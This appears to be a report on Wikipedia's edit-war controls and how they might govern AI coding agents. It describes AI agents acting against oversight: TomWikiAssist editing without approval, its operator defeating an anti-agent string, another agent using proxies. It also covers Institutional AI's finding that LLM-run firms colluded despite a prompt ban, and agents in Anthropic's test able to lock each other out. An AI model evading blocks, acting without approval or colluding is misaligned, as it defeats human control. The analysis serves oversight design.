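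A few weeks later, two editors, 172 and Silverback, each made three reverts to "History of Russia". Silverback reported 172, who had also made a different revert the day before. The dispute over which reverts counted toward the limit led to a "block war" in which several administrators temporarily lost their powers, and one of them later left Wikipedia, according to The Signpost's *Block war and desysoping* (2005).

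Extra accounts were a problem from the beginning. In the week of the dispute over "Race", a user called CheeseDreams seemed to be editing under several similar names, and an account called Tigermoon restored one of CheeseDreams's edits. Automatic blocks on internet addresses had little effect because CheeseDreams used a dial-up connection. Extra accounts would also let an editor get around the revert limit, though the Signpost doesn't report that these accounts were meant for that.

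By 2009, editors had merged the three-revert rule's separate page into the broader policy on edit warring. *Discussion Report and Miscellaneous Articulations* (Dank, 2009) reports that an editor called FT2 thought the merger was overdue, because the general principle against edit warring should come before the one example with a hard limit.

### One revert, then discussion

Some pages have a one-revert rule, which works like the three-revert rule but forbids a second revert within 24 hours, or sometimes within a week or a month. It may also require editors to discuss each revert on the talk page. According to Wikipedia's general sanctions page, administrators not involved in a dispute can restrict reverts on particular pages in contentious topics, which are subjects under stricter supervision. They can also impose the one-revert rule on an individual editor. A zero-revert rule bans reverting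 altogether.

Many editors voluntarily follow a similar custom called "bold, revert, discuss". One editor makes a change without asking first. If another editor reverts it, the two discuss it instead of reverting again. The custom comes from an essay, not a policy, which Geiger and Halfaker describe as one of the most widely cited essays on English Wikipedia.

The custom and the numerical limits can leave different versions in place. Suppose the bridge article says 1887, Ann changes it to 1889, and Ben reverts her. Under the custom, they then talk while the article says 1887. If they ignore the custom and make three reverts each, Ben runs out first because he reverted first. Ann then makes her third revert, and the article says 1889. A limit of one revert each gives the same result. Counting reverts alone therefore favours whoever made the change, provided nobody else joins in and Ann's original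 edit doesn't count as a revert. If it does count, she runs out first and the article still says 1887.

The three-revert limit probably doesn't decide many edit wars. If it did, the first person to revert would usually lose, but Chhabra and colleagues found that the first person to revert won 59% of the time. Most exchanges end long before anyone reaches three reverts, and other editors often join in. Two agents that never tire would reach the limit much more often.

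### Whether the rule reduced edit warring

No study seems to isolate the rule's effect. The best evidence is a before-and-after comparison by Buriol, Castillo and colleagues (2006). *Temporal Analysis of the Wikigraph* measured "double reverts", in which an editor answers a revert with another revert, as a share of all reverts. After the rule took effect in November 2004, this share fell almost immediately from 7.8% to less than 4%, and it stayed below 5% until the data ended in 2006.

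The speed of the fall suggests that the rule mattered, because gradual changes in who was editing wouldn't halve the figure so quickly. The rule doesn't forbid a double revert, but it shortens the long exchanges that contain many of them. An exchange of ten reverts between two editors includes nine replies, but if each editor stops at three, the exchange has six reverts and five replies.

But Buriol and colleagues found reverts by searching edit summaries for "revert" or "rv". Once a fourth revert could get someone blocked, editors had a reason to leave those words out, which would lower the count even if they reverted just as often. The researchers also had no comparison group, and editors may have voted for enforcement when edit wars were unusually bad and likely to subside anyway. The rule probably reduced quick retaliation, at least at first, but nobody can tell from these figures by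 how much.

Comparing language editions doesn't settle the question either. *Dynamics of Disagreement* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri, 2016) analysed about 4.7 million reverts made in 13 editions up to 2011. On English Wikipedia, 18.3% of the links from a reverter to the person reverted were matched by a link in the other direction, the lowest figure of the 13. The figure was 22.4% for German and 29.4% for Persian. The English rule might have helped, but the English network also had 12 times as many editors as the next largest, so any two of them were less likely to meet again. The paper didn't test revert limits or compare editions by their rules.

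Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that editors came to the defence of people who had been reverted, and did so more often than chance would explain. A limit on individuals can't prevent this, because each defender is allowed three more reverts a day. The policy even treats an unprompted revert by somebody else as a sign of consensus. In the war over the Atatürk article, 20 accounts took part in 105 reverts over two days. If each account had belonged to a different person, they could have made 120 reverts in that time without anyone breaking the rule.

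Reverting therefore remains common on busy pages. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (2014) reports that, more than 80% of the time, 62 heavily edited pages went no longer than a day without a revert. The rule is meant to stop one person from reverting repeatedly, and some of these reverts removed vandalism, so their frequency doesn't mean that the rule failed.

Most editors seem to stay within the limit when others can identify them. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) studied edits made through Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address. Wikipedia tries to block Tor, but some edits got through. Among 1,577 reverts from Tor, the researchers found 30 violations by single addresses, compared with 13 in three groups of other editors. The methods differed, though, because the researchers had every Tor edit but only samples of the others, for which they looked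 up the reverts made in the following 48 hours.

Tor users can change address in the middle of an edit war, so the researchers also counted reverts from all Tor addresses together. They found 102 possible violations. Part of the increase comes from counting three reverts in a day as well as four. Different people could also have been using Tor on the same page. But the researchers checked dozens of these cases and found that the reverts typically restored a version written from another Tor address, which suggests one person using several addresses. They point out that the rule gives editors a reason to seek anonymity.

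Wikipedia's public histories would allow a better test. A researcher could count the editors who made one, two, three, four or five reverts to a page within 24 hours. If the limit changes behaviour, there should be unusually many editors at three and few at four, and no such pattern before November 2004. Comparing pages before and after they come under the one-revert rule would be less convincing, because administrators tend to impose it when a dispute is at its worst, and the dispute might have calmed down without it.

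### The bot conflicts under the same limit

Mathbot and FrescoBot's 41 reverts were spread over about 30 months, so thinly that neither bot would have broken even the one-revert rule. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II also reached 41 reverts, but on one article in four days. Even if that figure covers both bots together, each made about five a day. At an even pace, one bot would have made its fourth revert, the seventh between them, after about 17 hours.

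If software had only paused the bots after three reverts, they could have started again the next day. They were fighting on 15 pages, so at three reverts each per page they could have made 90 a day and passed their actual total of 396 within five days without breaking the limit. Wikipedia's rule does more because a report brings in an administrator, who can see that one bot is broken and keep it blocked until its operator has fixed it.

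A strict count would also have penalized AnomieBOT as much as Cyberbot II, although AnomieBOT was restoring text that Cyberbot II had deleted by mistake. The vandalism exemption wouldn't clearly cover AnomieBOT's reverts, because Cyberbot II's operator meant well. Here too, a person would have to decide which bot to stop.

### Revert budgets for coding agents

If a repository allows each agent three reverts per file per day, an operator running 20 agents can revert the same file 60 times a day, or make 600 reverts across ten files. If the repository counts all of the operator's agents together, as Wikipedia counts a person's accounts, the operator can make 3 reverts per file per day, or 30 across ten files.

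Counting reverts by operator also helps when the agents on both sides of a conflict work for the same operator. If one agent sorts a list from A to Z and another sorts it from Z to A, they share three reverts and then have to stop, and the operator who gave both instructions can choose one. The drawback is that two conflicting agents can use up the reverts that the operator's other 18 agents need for ordinary corrections to that file.

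A daily limit works better on people than on agents. A person who has to stop for a day may calm down or lose interest. An agent that still has the same instructions can start again whenever the window reopens, and at three reverts a day it could revert one file 1,095 times in a year. A Wikipedia administrator would recognise this as gaming the rule, but software that only counts daily reverts would allow it.

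The alternative is to limit reciprocated reverts, however much time passes between them. After one agent has reverted another and the second has reverted back, neither may revert the other on that piece of code until a person makes a new decision. The table compares this rule with the two Wikipedia limits, assuming software blocks the first revert over the limit.

| Case | Three per page in 24 hours | One per page in 24 hours | No third revert without a new decision |
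|---|---|---|---|
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Never stops them | Never stops them | Stops them within a month or two |
| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | Pauses them on the first day | Pauses them within hours | Stops them within hours |
| Xqbot and DarknessBot updating a redirect | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

The last rule would rarely interfere with routine work. In Geiger and Halfaker's data, only about 1.5% of the reverts between bots belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts on the same article. Some of those were probably maintenance as well, for example when people renamed an article several times. The count therefore has to reset with each new decision. The rule also needs a way to recognise a revert. Wikipedia's rule can cover partial and manual reverts because people judge them, but a program would miss some.

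Any limit on reverts also needs a rule for which version stays when the reverts run out. If the latest version stays, agents gain by going last, as they did in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment. A repository could instead return to the version from before the dispute, as "bold, revert, discuss" does. This removes the advantage of going last but lets an objector stall with a single revert, which keeps the old code in place until somebody decides. So whoever decides needs a deadline, and the agents have to wait for the decision.

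Exemptions for urgent repairs are harder to design. An agent that has used up its reverts should still be able to undo a change that takes down a payment page or publishes a password. But in Anthropic's test, each agent thought the others were sabotaging it, so all three would probably have claimed an exemption for removing vandalism.

Wikipedia exempts reverts of edits that any well-intentioned user would recognise as vandalism. The closest equivalent in code is a check that the agent doesn't control, such as a required test that fails before the revert and passes afterwards. Even with such a check, the exemption should cover only the first repair or two. AnomieBOT's repairs would have passed every time, and it would have gone on repairing the same reference while Cyberbot II kept breaking it. If the same damage comes back, somebody needs to stop whatever is causing it.

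### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

The easiest way to give agents a revert limit is to write it in their prompt. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a written rule works without enforcement, although its agents ran companies in a simulated market and did not write code.

Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products. In every round, the firms chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't message each other, but they could collude by each leaving one product to the other, which keeps prices high. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under normal competition. They ran each arrangement 90 times, using three models in six pairings.

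| Result | No rule | Written ban in the prompt | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with it than without it. In the last arrangement, a program monitored the public market data for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm between 35% and 100% of its profit for the round, and could then suspend it from the market. Firms that returned to competing could regain their standing. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

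Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $500 a round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty has to cost at least $1,000.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Firms in the last arrangement also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover it, so they had more information than firms with only a written ban. The program checked for some of the same signs the researchers used to score collusion. A firm could have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

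A coding agent has no profits to fine, so the formula doesn't carry over directly. But both kinds of agent can have a reason to break a rule. A firm earns more by colluding, and a coding agent may be unable to finish its task without another revert. A three-revert limit in the prompt can then conflict with the rest of the prompt, which asks for the change.

A repository can also refuse the extra revert, whereas Wikipedia's software accepts the fourth revert and an administrator may block the editor afterwards. A check on incoming changes could compare each one with the file's history, count the operator's recent reverts and reject any revert over the limit before it reaches the main version. The limit would then apply whether or not the agent has read the rule or would be deterred by a penalty. The check has to run somewhere the agents can't change it, unlike the shared machine in Anthropic's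 test. The rejection should also name the conflicting request and the person who can settle the conflict, because otherwise the agent may look for another way to make the same change.

### Automations that set each other off

Simple automations can also undo each other's changes, and much faster than Wikipedia's bots did. GitHub's Actions service runs a workflow, a prepared list of steps, when something happens in a repository. Suppose one workflow converts a file's indentation to tabs after every push, and another converts it to spaces. Each pushes its result, which starts the other. If each run takes a minute, they make 1,440 pushes a day.

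GitHub prevents the simplest version of this loop. It gives each workflow run a temporary key, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, for making changes to the repository, and a push made with that key doesn't start another workflow. In the example, a programmer's push starts both workflows, but the workflows' own pushes start nothing, so the loop stops, though the two may still conflict once. GitHub makes exceptions for two kinds of event that a workflow uses to start another deliberately.

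This works without counting reverts or deciding who is right, but it also stops tests that normally run after a push from running on the workflow's own changes. Teams that want those tests often give the workflow a different key, such as one belonging to a person or an app, which makes loops possible again. The safeguard also doesn't cover a coding agent that pushes from its own account.

Teams could cover these cases by attaching a counter to each automated change. A person's change would count as zero, an agent's response to it as one, and another agent's response to that as two. The repository would stop triggering agents when the count reached a limit, say five. That leaves enough room for one agent to write code, a second to review it and the first to fix it. But a counter works only when one change triggers the next. Mathbot ran every day whether or not FrescoBot had edited its lists,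 so neither GitHub's restriction nor a counter would have stopped the two bots.

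## Approving, identifying and stopping automated editors

A revert limit takes effect only after two bots have started undoing each other's work, but English Wikipedia also reviews bots before they run. A committee of bot developers and other editors, the Bot Approvals Group, does this review. Geiger and Halfaker trace the group back to 2004. It approves each task separately, so a bot with permission to fix redirects needs another approval before it can start adding notices to protected pages.

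### From request to approval

The operator posts a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run and whether a person will check its edits. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator must show that the task is harmless and useful and that other editors agree to it, often by linking to a discussion. A member of the group then usually allows a short trial, and the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes any mistakes. Anyone may comment, and if the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (an editor who can grant special rights) marks the account as a bot.

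The discussion is meant to stop tasks that nobody wants, and the trial to catch programming errors. But the discussion works only if the right people see it. According to the policy, agreements among a few editors on a quiet page have often caused controversy later.

This happened with HagermanBot, whose history Geiger tells in a chapter of the Institute of Network Cultures' *Critical Point of View* (2011). The bot added missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. Volunteers already did this by hand, and signing was already a guideline. Its operator, Hagerman, applied for approval in December 2006. One member of the group asked for a demonstration and some technical information, then approved the bot about 24 hours later. No other editor took part. HagermanBot signed 790 comments on its first day and made about 5,000 edits over the next five days.

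An editor called Sensemaker preferred to sign comments by typing the name by hand. The bot didn't recognise this as a signature, so it added notices saying the comments were unsigned, which Sensemaker usually removed. After about a dozen rounds in a few days, Sensemaker complained. Hagerman agreed to make an exception, then changed his mind when another editor pointed out that a typed name doesn't show when somebody wrote the comment. Other editors objected that the bot gave them no time to add a forgotten signature, or that it had turned a recommendation into a requirement by applying it to everybody at once. The review had established that the bot could sign comments, but it hadn't involved the people whose comments the bot would change.

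### Two approved bots with opposing rules

A review examines one bot at a time, even when many people take part. FrescoBot's task of removing repeated text from links and Mathbot's task of updating lists were each sensible, but they contradicted each other. Somebody had to compare the two tasks to see this, and the policy has no step for doing so. It mentions tasks that duplicate existing ones, but only as candidates for quick approval.

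A trial would probably have missed the problem too. Mathbot maintained 54 lists, and English Wikipedia had about 3.2 million articles in January 2010, so a FrescoBot trial on 50 randomly chosen articles would have had about a one in 1,200 chance of including one of those lists. The real chance was higher, because FrescoBot visited only pages with repeated text in their links. But to notice the problem, somebody would also have had to look at the list again after Mathbot's next daily update.

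Such contradictions are easy to find by running one bot on a copy of a page, then the other, then the first again. If the third run restores text that the second run changed, the two bots have opposing rules. Here, Mathbot's second run would have undone FrescoBot's changes. Twenty bots make 190 pairs, which software can test automatically. It would have to repeat the test whenever someone changed a bot's code, since a bug like Cyberbot II's can appear long after approval. The test wouldn't have caught the conflict between RussBot and Cydebot, whose instructions didn't clash until editors renamed a category. It would also be less reliable for coding agents, because an agent may write something different on each run.

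The current policy might also have prevented the dispute over links by restricting bot edits that change a page's markup but not what readers see. Bots may make such edits only alongside a more substantial change or when editors have agreed to an exception. The policy also discourages reverting these edits and instructs people to contact the bot's operator instead. A similar rule would help in a repository, where agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment caused merge conflicts just by changing quotation marks.

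### Accounts, summaries and speed

Once a bureaucrat has marked an account as a bot, its edits disappear by default from the list of recent changes that volunteers watch. Bots made about 16% of all edits to English Wikipedia around 2009, according to Geiger's chapter for the Institute of Network Cultures, so hiding them makes the list much easier to use. But it also hides a bot's mistakes from some of the people most likely to notice them.

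A separate account lets people trace a bot's edits to its operator. This fails if the bot gets logged out and keeps editing under an IP address, so new bots must use a check that stops them from editing while logged out.

Bots must also explain each edit in the edit summary. If someone other than the operator directs a bot, as administrators did with Cydebot, the policy requires the bot to verify that person's identity and publish their name, usually in the summary. A summary can link to the decision behind an edit, so another bot's operator can tell whether the edit reflects a new decision or is a mistake. This helps only if the bot does what its summary describes, and Cyberbot II did not.

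Under the policy, a bot should edit slowly enough for people to review its work, and renaming categories can go more slowly than removing vandalism. Speed limits reduce the damage a faulty bot can do before someone stops it, but they do little to prevent edit wars. AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II made 396 reverts in about four days, or one every 15 minutes, and HagermanBot made less than one edit a minute. All three were far below the usual limit of twenty edits a minute.

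### Opting out and stopping a bot

An editor named Rich Farmbrough proposed settling the dispute over HagermanBot by letting people opt out. He thought Hagerman had interpreted the guideline correctly, but that editors would accept bots only if bots behaved better than people. Hagerman agreed the next day and created a list of people whose comments the bot would leave alone. When others complained, he pointed them to the list. Farmbrough soon created a marker called "nobots", which editors can put on a page to keep away any bot that checks for it. The approvals group later required newsletter bots to let people opt out too.

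Opting out ended the argument without settling who was right, but other readers could no longer easily see who had written some comments and when. It also works only if bots check for the marker, and one that doesn't will edit the page anyway. In a repository, a team could mark a file as closed to agents and have the server reject their changes to it. The team would then have to decide who may add the marker, since an operator could otherwise use it to protect bad code from repair.

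If a bot causes trouble, editors are supposed to contact its operator first, and the operator has to respond. Many bots have a stop button that other people can use, and some read an on/off setting from a wiki page. If that doesn't work or the problem is urgent, any administrator can block the bot. Editors can also ask the approvals group to publicly re-examine the bot's approval, which may lead to new conditions or revocation. The group has no power over operators, so complaints about their behaviour go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process, and the hardest cases can reach the Arbitration Committee.

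All of this depends on someone noticing the problem, and nobody raised the conflict between Mathbot and FrescoBot for more than two years. An operator can also misuse a bot that works correctly. In November 2006, the administrator Tawker nominated his anti-vandalism bot, AntiVandalBot, for the Arbitration Committee, at least partly as a joke. When another editor removed the bot's candidate statement, Tawker had the bot restore it as if the removal were vandalism. About two weeks later, Tawker approved HagermanBot.

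### Whether approval reduced conflict

Geiger and Halfaker point out that almost a decade of research on the governance of Wikipedia's bots had not reported conflict on the scale that Tsvetkova and colleagues described. They found that bots undid very few of each other's edits, as one would expect if approval worked. But they didn't compare approved bots with unapproved ones, or the years before the group began with the years after, and most bots may simply have had tasks that didn't overlap. No one seems to have published counts of the requests the group has declined, the approvals it has withdrawn or the times administrators have blocked bots.

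The approval system didn't prevent the conflicts between Mathbot and FrescoBot, between Cyberbot II and AnomieBOT, or between RussBot and Cydebot. Each ended when a developer fixed the code, switched off the bot or corrected its instructions. These cases support having an operator whom people can reach more than they support reviewing bots in advance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, though, because a conflict they prevented would leave no reverts to count. Wikipedia archives bot approval requests, so a researcher could count how often reviewers noticed that a proposed task would clash with another bot's.

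Müller-Birn and colleagues studied disputes among people on German Wikipedia over what to automate. According to Geiger and Halfaker's summary, they treated bots and features of Wikipedia's own software as two ways for developers to turn a community's agreement into code, which they warned makes a rule easier to enforce but harder to change. They also described a developer who caused a controversy by extending a bot beyond its approved task.

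The approval process may therefore move some arguments earlier without reducing their number. That is still useful, because people aren't changing the article while they argue over a request. But most of the argument over HagermanBot came after approval, when the bot had already made thousands of edits.

### An AI agent without approval

In early March 2026, volunteers reviewing new articles noticed AI-written text from an account called TomWikiAssist. The account replied that it was an AI agent, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The agent's operator had built it with Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its own. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reported that the agent's articles included "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight". An editor blocked the account. In a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, the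 agent acknowledged that it hadn't applied for approval and called the block fair.

The bot policy arguably covered this case already, since it defines bots as programs that generally need no more human decisions once they are running. Finding the agent was harder, because it edited at a human pace from an ordinary account and the rules on "bot-like editing" deal mainly with speed and volume. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used residential proxies, services that route traffic through home internet connections. The reports about these two accounts show how difficult it is to enforce approval when an operator doesn't ask for it, though they don't describe edit wars.

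Wikipedians tried to stop TomWikiAssist with a string of characters and with a block on its account. The string was designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting after an editor first used it. About a week later, the agent, by then blocked, answered a question on its talk page, which blocked accounts can usually still edit. Somebody posted the string again, but it had no effect. Code changes on GitHub suggested that the operator had altered the agent in the meantime. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, and it lost access to the talk page as well. The operator could defeat the string by changing the agent's code, but the block was part of Wikipedia's software and kept working.

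The agent had also published a full name that it said was its operator's. It was unclear whether the name was right, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing editors' identities. An approved bot avoids this problem because its user page links to its operator's account, where people can leave complaints without knowing the operator's real name.

Later in March, English Wikipedia tightened its guideline on writing articles with large language models after a discussion among more than 40 editors, most of whom supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The old guideline banned only articles that AI wrote from scratch, while the new one also forbids using AI to add to or rewrite existing articles. Editors may still use AI to translate articles from other language editions, under separate guidance, and to improve their own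 writing, provided they check the result and the model adds nothing of its own. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes a slightly later version that narrows the exception for editors' own writing to "basic copyedits". Editors need evidence beyond writing style to justify sanctions.

The guideline covers how someone produced the text, while the bot policy covers who or what makes the edit. An agent that writes articles now breaks the guideline even if it has its own account and a responsible operator. An agent that only repairs dead links might still be able to get approval. According to AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales was more cautious in June, saying Wikipedia wouldn't let AI edit directly, though agents could alert editors to news they might otherwise miss. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, the Wikimedia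 Foundation reported in October that OpenAI agents had tried to edit Wikipedia earlier in the year without the required disclosure and approval.

### The same controls in a repository

How many of these controls a repository can use depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A company's private repository is usually in the first situation, so the company can impose every step that Wikipedia uses. An open-source project that accepts changes from strangers can control its repository but not their agents.

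Reid and colleagues say that standards for agent identity, among other things, are still missing. They also note that the software around a model can make an agent stop for approval before it acts. That helps the agent's operator, but an outside project can't tell whether the operator has switched it on. Their analysis leaves out people who break agreed rules, so it doesn't cover operators who run agents on Wikipedia without asking permission.

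Suppose a programmer called Ann asks an agent to change the team's code. The agent should have its own account, with Ann listed as its operator. The author's name on a Git commit is weak evidence of who made it, because anyone can change the setting it comes from, and an agent working on Ann's computer may use her login. With separate accounts, the team can count reverts across all of Ann's agents and block one agent without blocking Ann.

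The agent's permission should cover only request 412. The agent could receive a key that expires when the request closes, like the temporary key GitHub gives each workflow run, and a check on the server could reject changes outside the sorting code and its tests. On Wikipedia, only an administrator may run a bot with administrator powers, and if the operator loses those powers, the bot normally does too. An agent's permissions likewise shouldn't exceed its operator's, but most tasks need much less. An agent rewriting a backend in Rust needs to read and write code, but it doesn't need the power to lock other agents out of the machine, which Anthropic's three agents had.

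Reviewing each task is practical for Wikipedia because a bot may repeat the same one for years. A coding agent may get several new tasks in a day, and a 24-hour review of each would take longer than most of the work. A team could instead approve kinds of work, such as fixing failed tests, after a trial of each. Wikipedia allows something similar for bots whose tasks depend on context, such as removing vandalism, if editors accept the bot's error rate. The team would have to repeat the trial when an operator switches to a different model, since models given the same instructions behaved very differently in Anthropic's test.

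Every commit should also link to its instruction, for example with the line "Request: 412" at the end of the message. Another agent that finds the changed sorting line could then look up what Ann wanted before replacing it. This might prevent some of the overwriting that Mediratta and colleagues saw when agents mistook each other's code for failed attempts at their own task. Software can check that request 412 exists and is still open, but a reviewer or a test has to check whether the commit does what Ann asked. A project that squashes several commits into one also has to keep their links.

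A rate limit on agents' pull requests should depend on how many the team can review. If 20 agents each open five a day and the team can review 40, the backlog grows by 60 every day, and the longer pull requests wait, the more likely they are to conflict with newer work. A limit of two a day per agent would keep the total to 40.

A stop control should work on the server, whatever the agent's own code does. Cancelling the agent's key prevents further changes but may leave the agent running and its scheduled jobs in place. The team would also have to cancel those jobs and any other keys the agent had created. Blocked accounts on Wikipedia can usually still write on their talk pages. Similarly, the agent could keep permission to comment on its request so that it can report unfinished work.

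Anyone on the team should be able to stop an agent, because its operator may be asleep. Other agents probably shouldn't be able to, because the fastest of Anthropic's three agents could have used a stop button to shut down the other two.

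## Locks and review before a change goes live

When several people are disrupting a page, blocking one account won't end the edit war, so an administrator can instead restrict who may edit the page, which Wikipedians call page protection. Edit filters and review systems also act before readers see a change. Filters check each edit against a pattern when the editor tries to save it, and review systems hold edits from less trusted people until somebody approves them.

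The table lists these controls, using the English Wikipedia protection levels from *Protection from Evil and Good* (Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). Two further levels cover templates and the site's interface.

| Control | Who applies it | How long it lasts | Whose edits it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-protection | An administrator | A set period or indefinitely | People without accounts, and accounts with under 4 days or 10 edits |
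| Extended confirmed protection | An administrator | A set period or indefinitely | People without accounts, and accounts with under 30 days or 500 edits |
| Full protection | An administrator | A set period or indefinitely | Everyone except administrators |
| Pending changes protection | An administrator | A set period or indefinitely | Nobody's, but logged-out readers don't see edits by new or unregistered people until a reviewer approves them |
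| Edit filter | Editors with a special permission | Until one of them switches it off | Anyone's, if the edit matches the pattern |
| Flagged revisions, in some other languages | The language edition's community | Usually permanently | Nobody's, but edits by less trusted people stay hidden until a reviewer approves them |

Administrators generally aren't supposed to protect a page before trouble starts. Any editor can ask for protection, and administrators granted about 66% of the 127,098 requests that Ruprechter and colleagues collected from 2012 to early 2023. Protection most commonly lasts a week.

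An edit filter can look for swear words or text entirely in capitals, and warn the editor, tag the edit or refuse to save it. This works on crude vandalism, but an edit that changes 1887 to 1889 matches no suspicious pattern. *Editorial governance under pressure* (Formisano, Hine and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on US politicians' pages during the 2024 election. Editors quickly reverted edits that a program rated as risky, while less obvious problems could stay up for a long time. The researchers read more than 1,700 edits and found overt misinformation in only about 1%, mostly as biased wording. A filter would struggle to recognise biased wording, and semi-protection doesn't stop an experienced editor from adding it.

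### Whether locking a page ends the conflict

Protection does keep people from editing. In *Page Protection*, Hill and Shaw (2015) compiled 355,532 periods of protection on English Wikipedia from 2008 to early 2015. Unregistered people edited during 6% of the protected periods, compared with 65% of the unprotected periods on the same pages. The 6% mostly reflects irregularities in the records.

Hill and Shaw wanted other researchers to take page protection into account, because they knew of no quantitative research on Wikipedia that did. Protection is concentrated on widely read pages. In one week of December 2013, protected articles made up 0.37% of the articles viewed but received 14% of the views. If reverts stop because an administrator has locked a page, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the editors have settled their dispute. The same mistake is possible with code. If a team stops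 accepting changes for a week before a release, conflicts between agents will fall even if the agents' changes are still incompatible.

Conflict often subsides without a lock. Ruprechter and colleagues found that editing surged before a request for protection and fell right afterwards, whether or not the administrator granted it. Comparing a page before and after protection therefore overstates the lock's effect, because some of the calm would have come anyway. The calm also doesn't always last. About 36% of the articles that received a temporary protection later received at least one more, and the article on the basketball player DeMarcus Cousins had 30.

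DeDeo looked for lasting effects of protection on his 62 heavily edited pages. Of 1,545 changes in protection, only 136 (8.8%) came within ten edits of a switch between a page's calmer and more conflicted periods, compared with the 2.3% expected by chance. When a tighter lock coincided with a switch, the page became calmer 80% of the time. Protection could reliably explain at most about 11% of the switches. But these periods lasted months on average, and even the calmer ones included edit wars, so a two-week lock could end an edit war without appearing in his results.

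A lock seems to have helped on Wikipedia's "Recession" article. In July 2022, editors fought over how to define a recession, and political commentators drew more people into the dispute. According to the *List of edit wars on Wikipedia*, an administrator stopped new users from editing, and the remaining editors agreed to explain that scholars and the public use the word in different ways. Nobody can tell from one case whether they would have agreed without the lock.

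### Lost contributions and the wrong version

To measure how protection affects article quality, Ruprechter and colleagues matched 24,154 protected articles with articles that administrators had declined to protect. The articles in each pair were similar in topic, quality, recent edits and recent reverts. A program scored their quality every week from features such as references and headings. Twelve weeks later, articles protected for a week or more scored only about 0.02 standard deviations higher than their matches.

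The average combines different results for good and poor articles. Low-quality articles lost about 0.04 standard deviations right after a seven-day protection, then recovered. High-quality ones had gained about 0.06 by the twelfth week, though that figure wasn't statistically significant. A passing stranger's edit can improve a poor article more than a good one, and can do more damage to a good one. The program can't judge whether an article is true or well written, and the study didn't measure whether the editors stopped fighting.

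Protection also changes who edits. In *Peer-Produced Moderation*, Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor (2023) studied 108 protected articles about internet culture and found that 75–85% of the people who had edited before the protection didn't return. Only about a quarter of the editors were anonymous, so many of those who didn't return must have had accounts. However, many people edit a page only once and would have left anyway. The total number of editors changed unpredictably, from about 100 fewer after protection to about 400 more. On the website of the research lab GroupLens, Ajmani (2023) summarizes a later study that found equally unpredictable results over 7, 14 and 30 days.

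A permanent barrier can do more harm than a temporary one. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (Hill and Shaw, 2021) examined 136 wikis that suddenly began requiring accounts. The change deterred a large share of the bad contributions, but most of the contributions it deterred were of higher quality.

Full protection can also favor one side, because the administrator has to leave some version in place. If an administrator locks the bridge article while it says 1887, the editor who prefers 1887 can wait for the two-week lock to expire, and only the other editor has a reason to compromise. Under Wikipedia's protection policy, anyone who wants a lock lifted should first ask the administrator who applied it, so the editor who dislikes the locked text has to make the request.

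### Holding edits for review

Holding an edit for review avoids some of these drawbacks, because people can still contribute. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied Flagged Revisions in 17 language editions of Wikipedia. Under this system, edits by trusted people appear at once. Other edits wait until a reviewer has checked them, and readers see the last approved version in the meantime. The study compared each edition's trend in the 12 months before the system started with its trend in the 12 months after.

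The number of rejected edits that readers could see fell sharply, by about 1.8 standard deviations for edits by people without accounts. This was nearly automatic, because reviewers now rejected those edits before publication. The share of edits that editors reverted didn't clearly change, so people don't seem to have started making better edits. Trusted editors could still publish immediately, so two of them could still fight an edit war in public.

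The drawbacks also looked modest. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return. People without accounts made fewer edits, though the researchers consider the evidence for this weak. Because the study covered so few Wikipedia editions, it could easily have missed effects smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

How long an edit waits for review depends heavily on the number of reviewers. German Wikipedia had 19,994 people who could review edits, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. In 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped adding the review system to more editions because of technical problems and the work needed to maintain it.

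### Protected branches and required reviewers

Programmers use similar controls, but many teams lock the main branch permanently, whereas Wikipedia keeps most pages open and locks them when there's trouble. A repository administrator makes the main branch a protected branch, which can stop everyone from pushing to it directly. Changes then have to arrive as pull requests with the required approvals and passing tests. This is closer to holding edits for review than to full protection, because agents can keep working on their own branches while they wait. The counterpart of full protection is a freeze, in which a team stops all merging, perhaps for a few days before a release.

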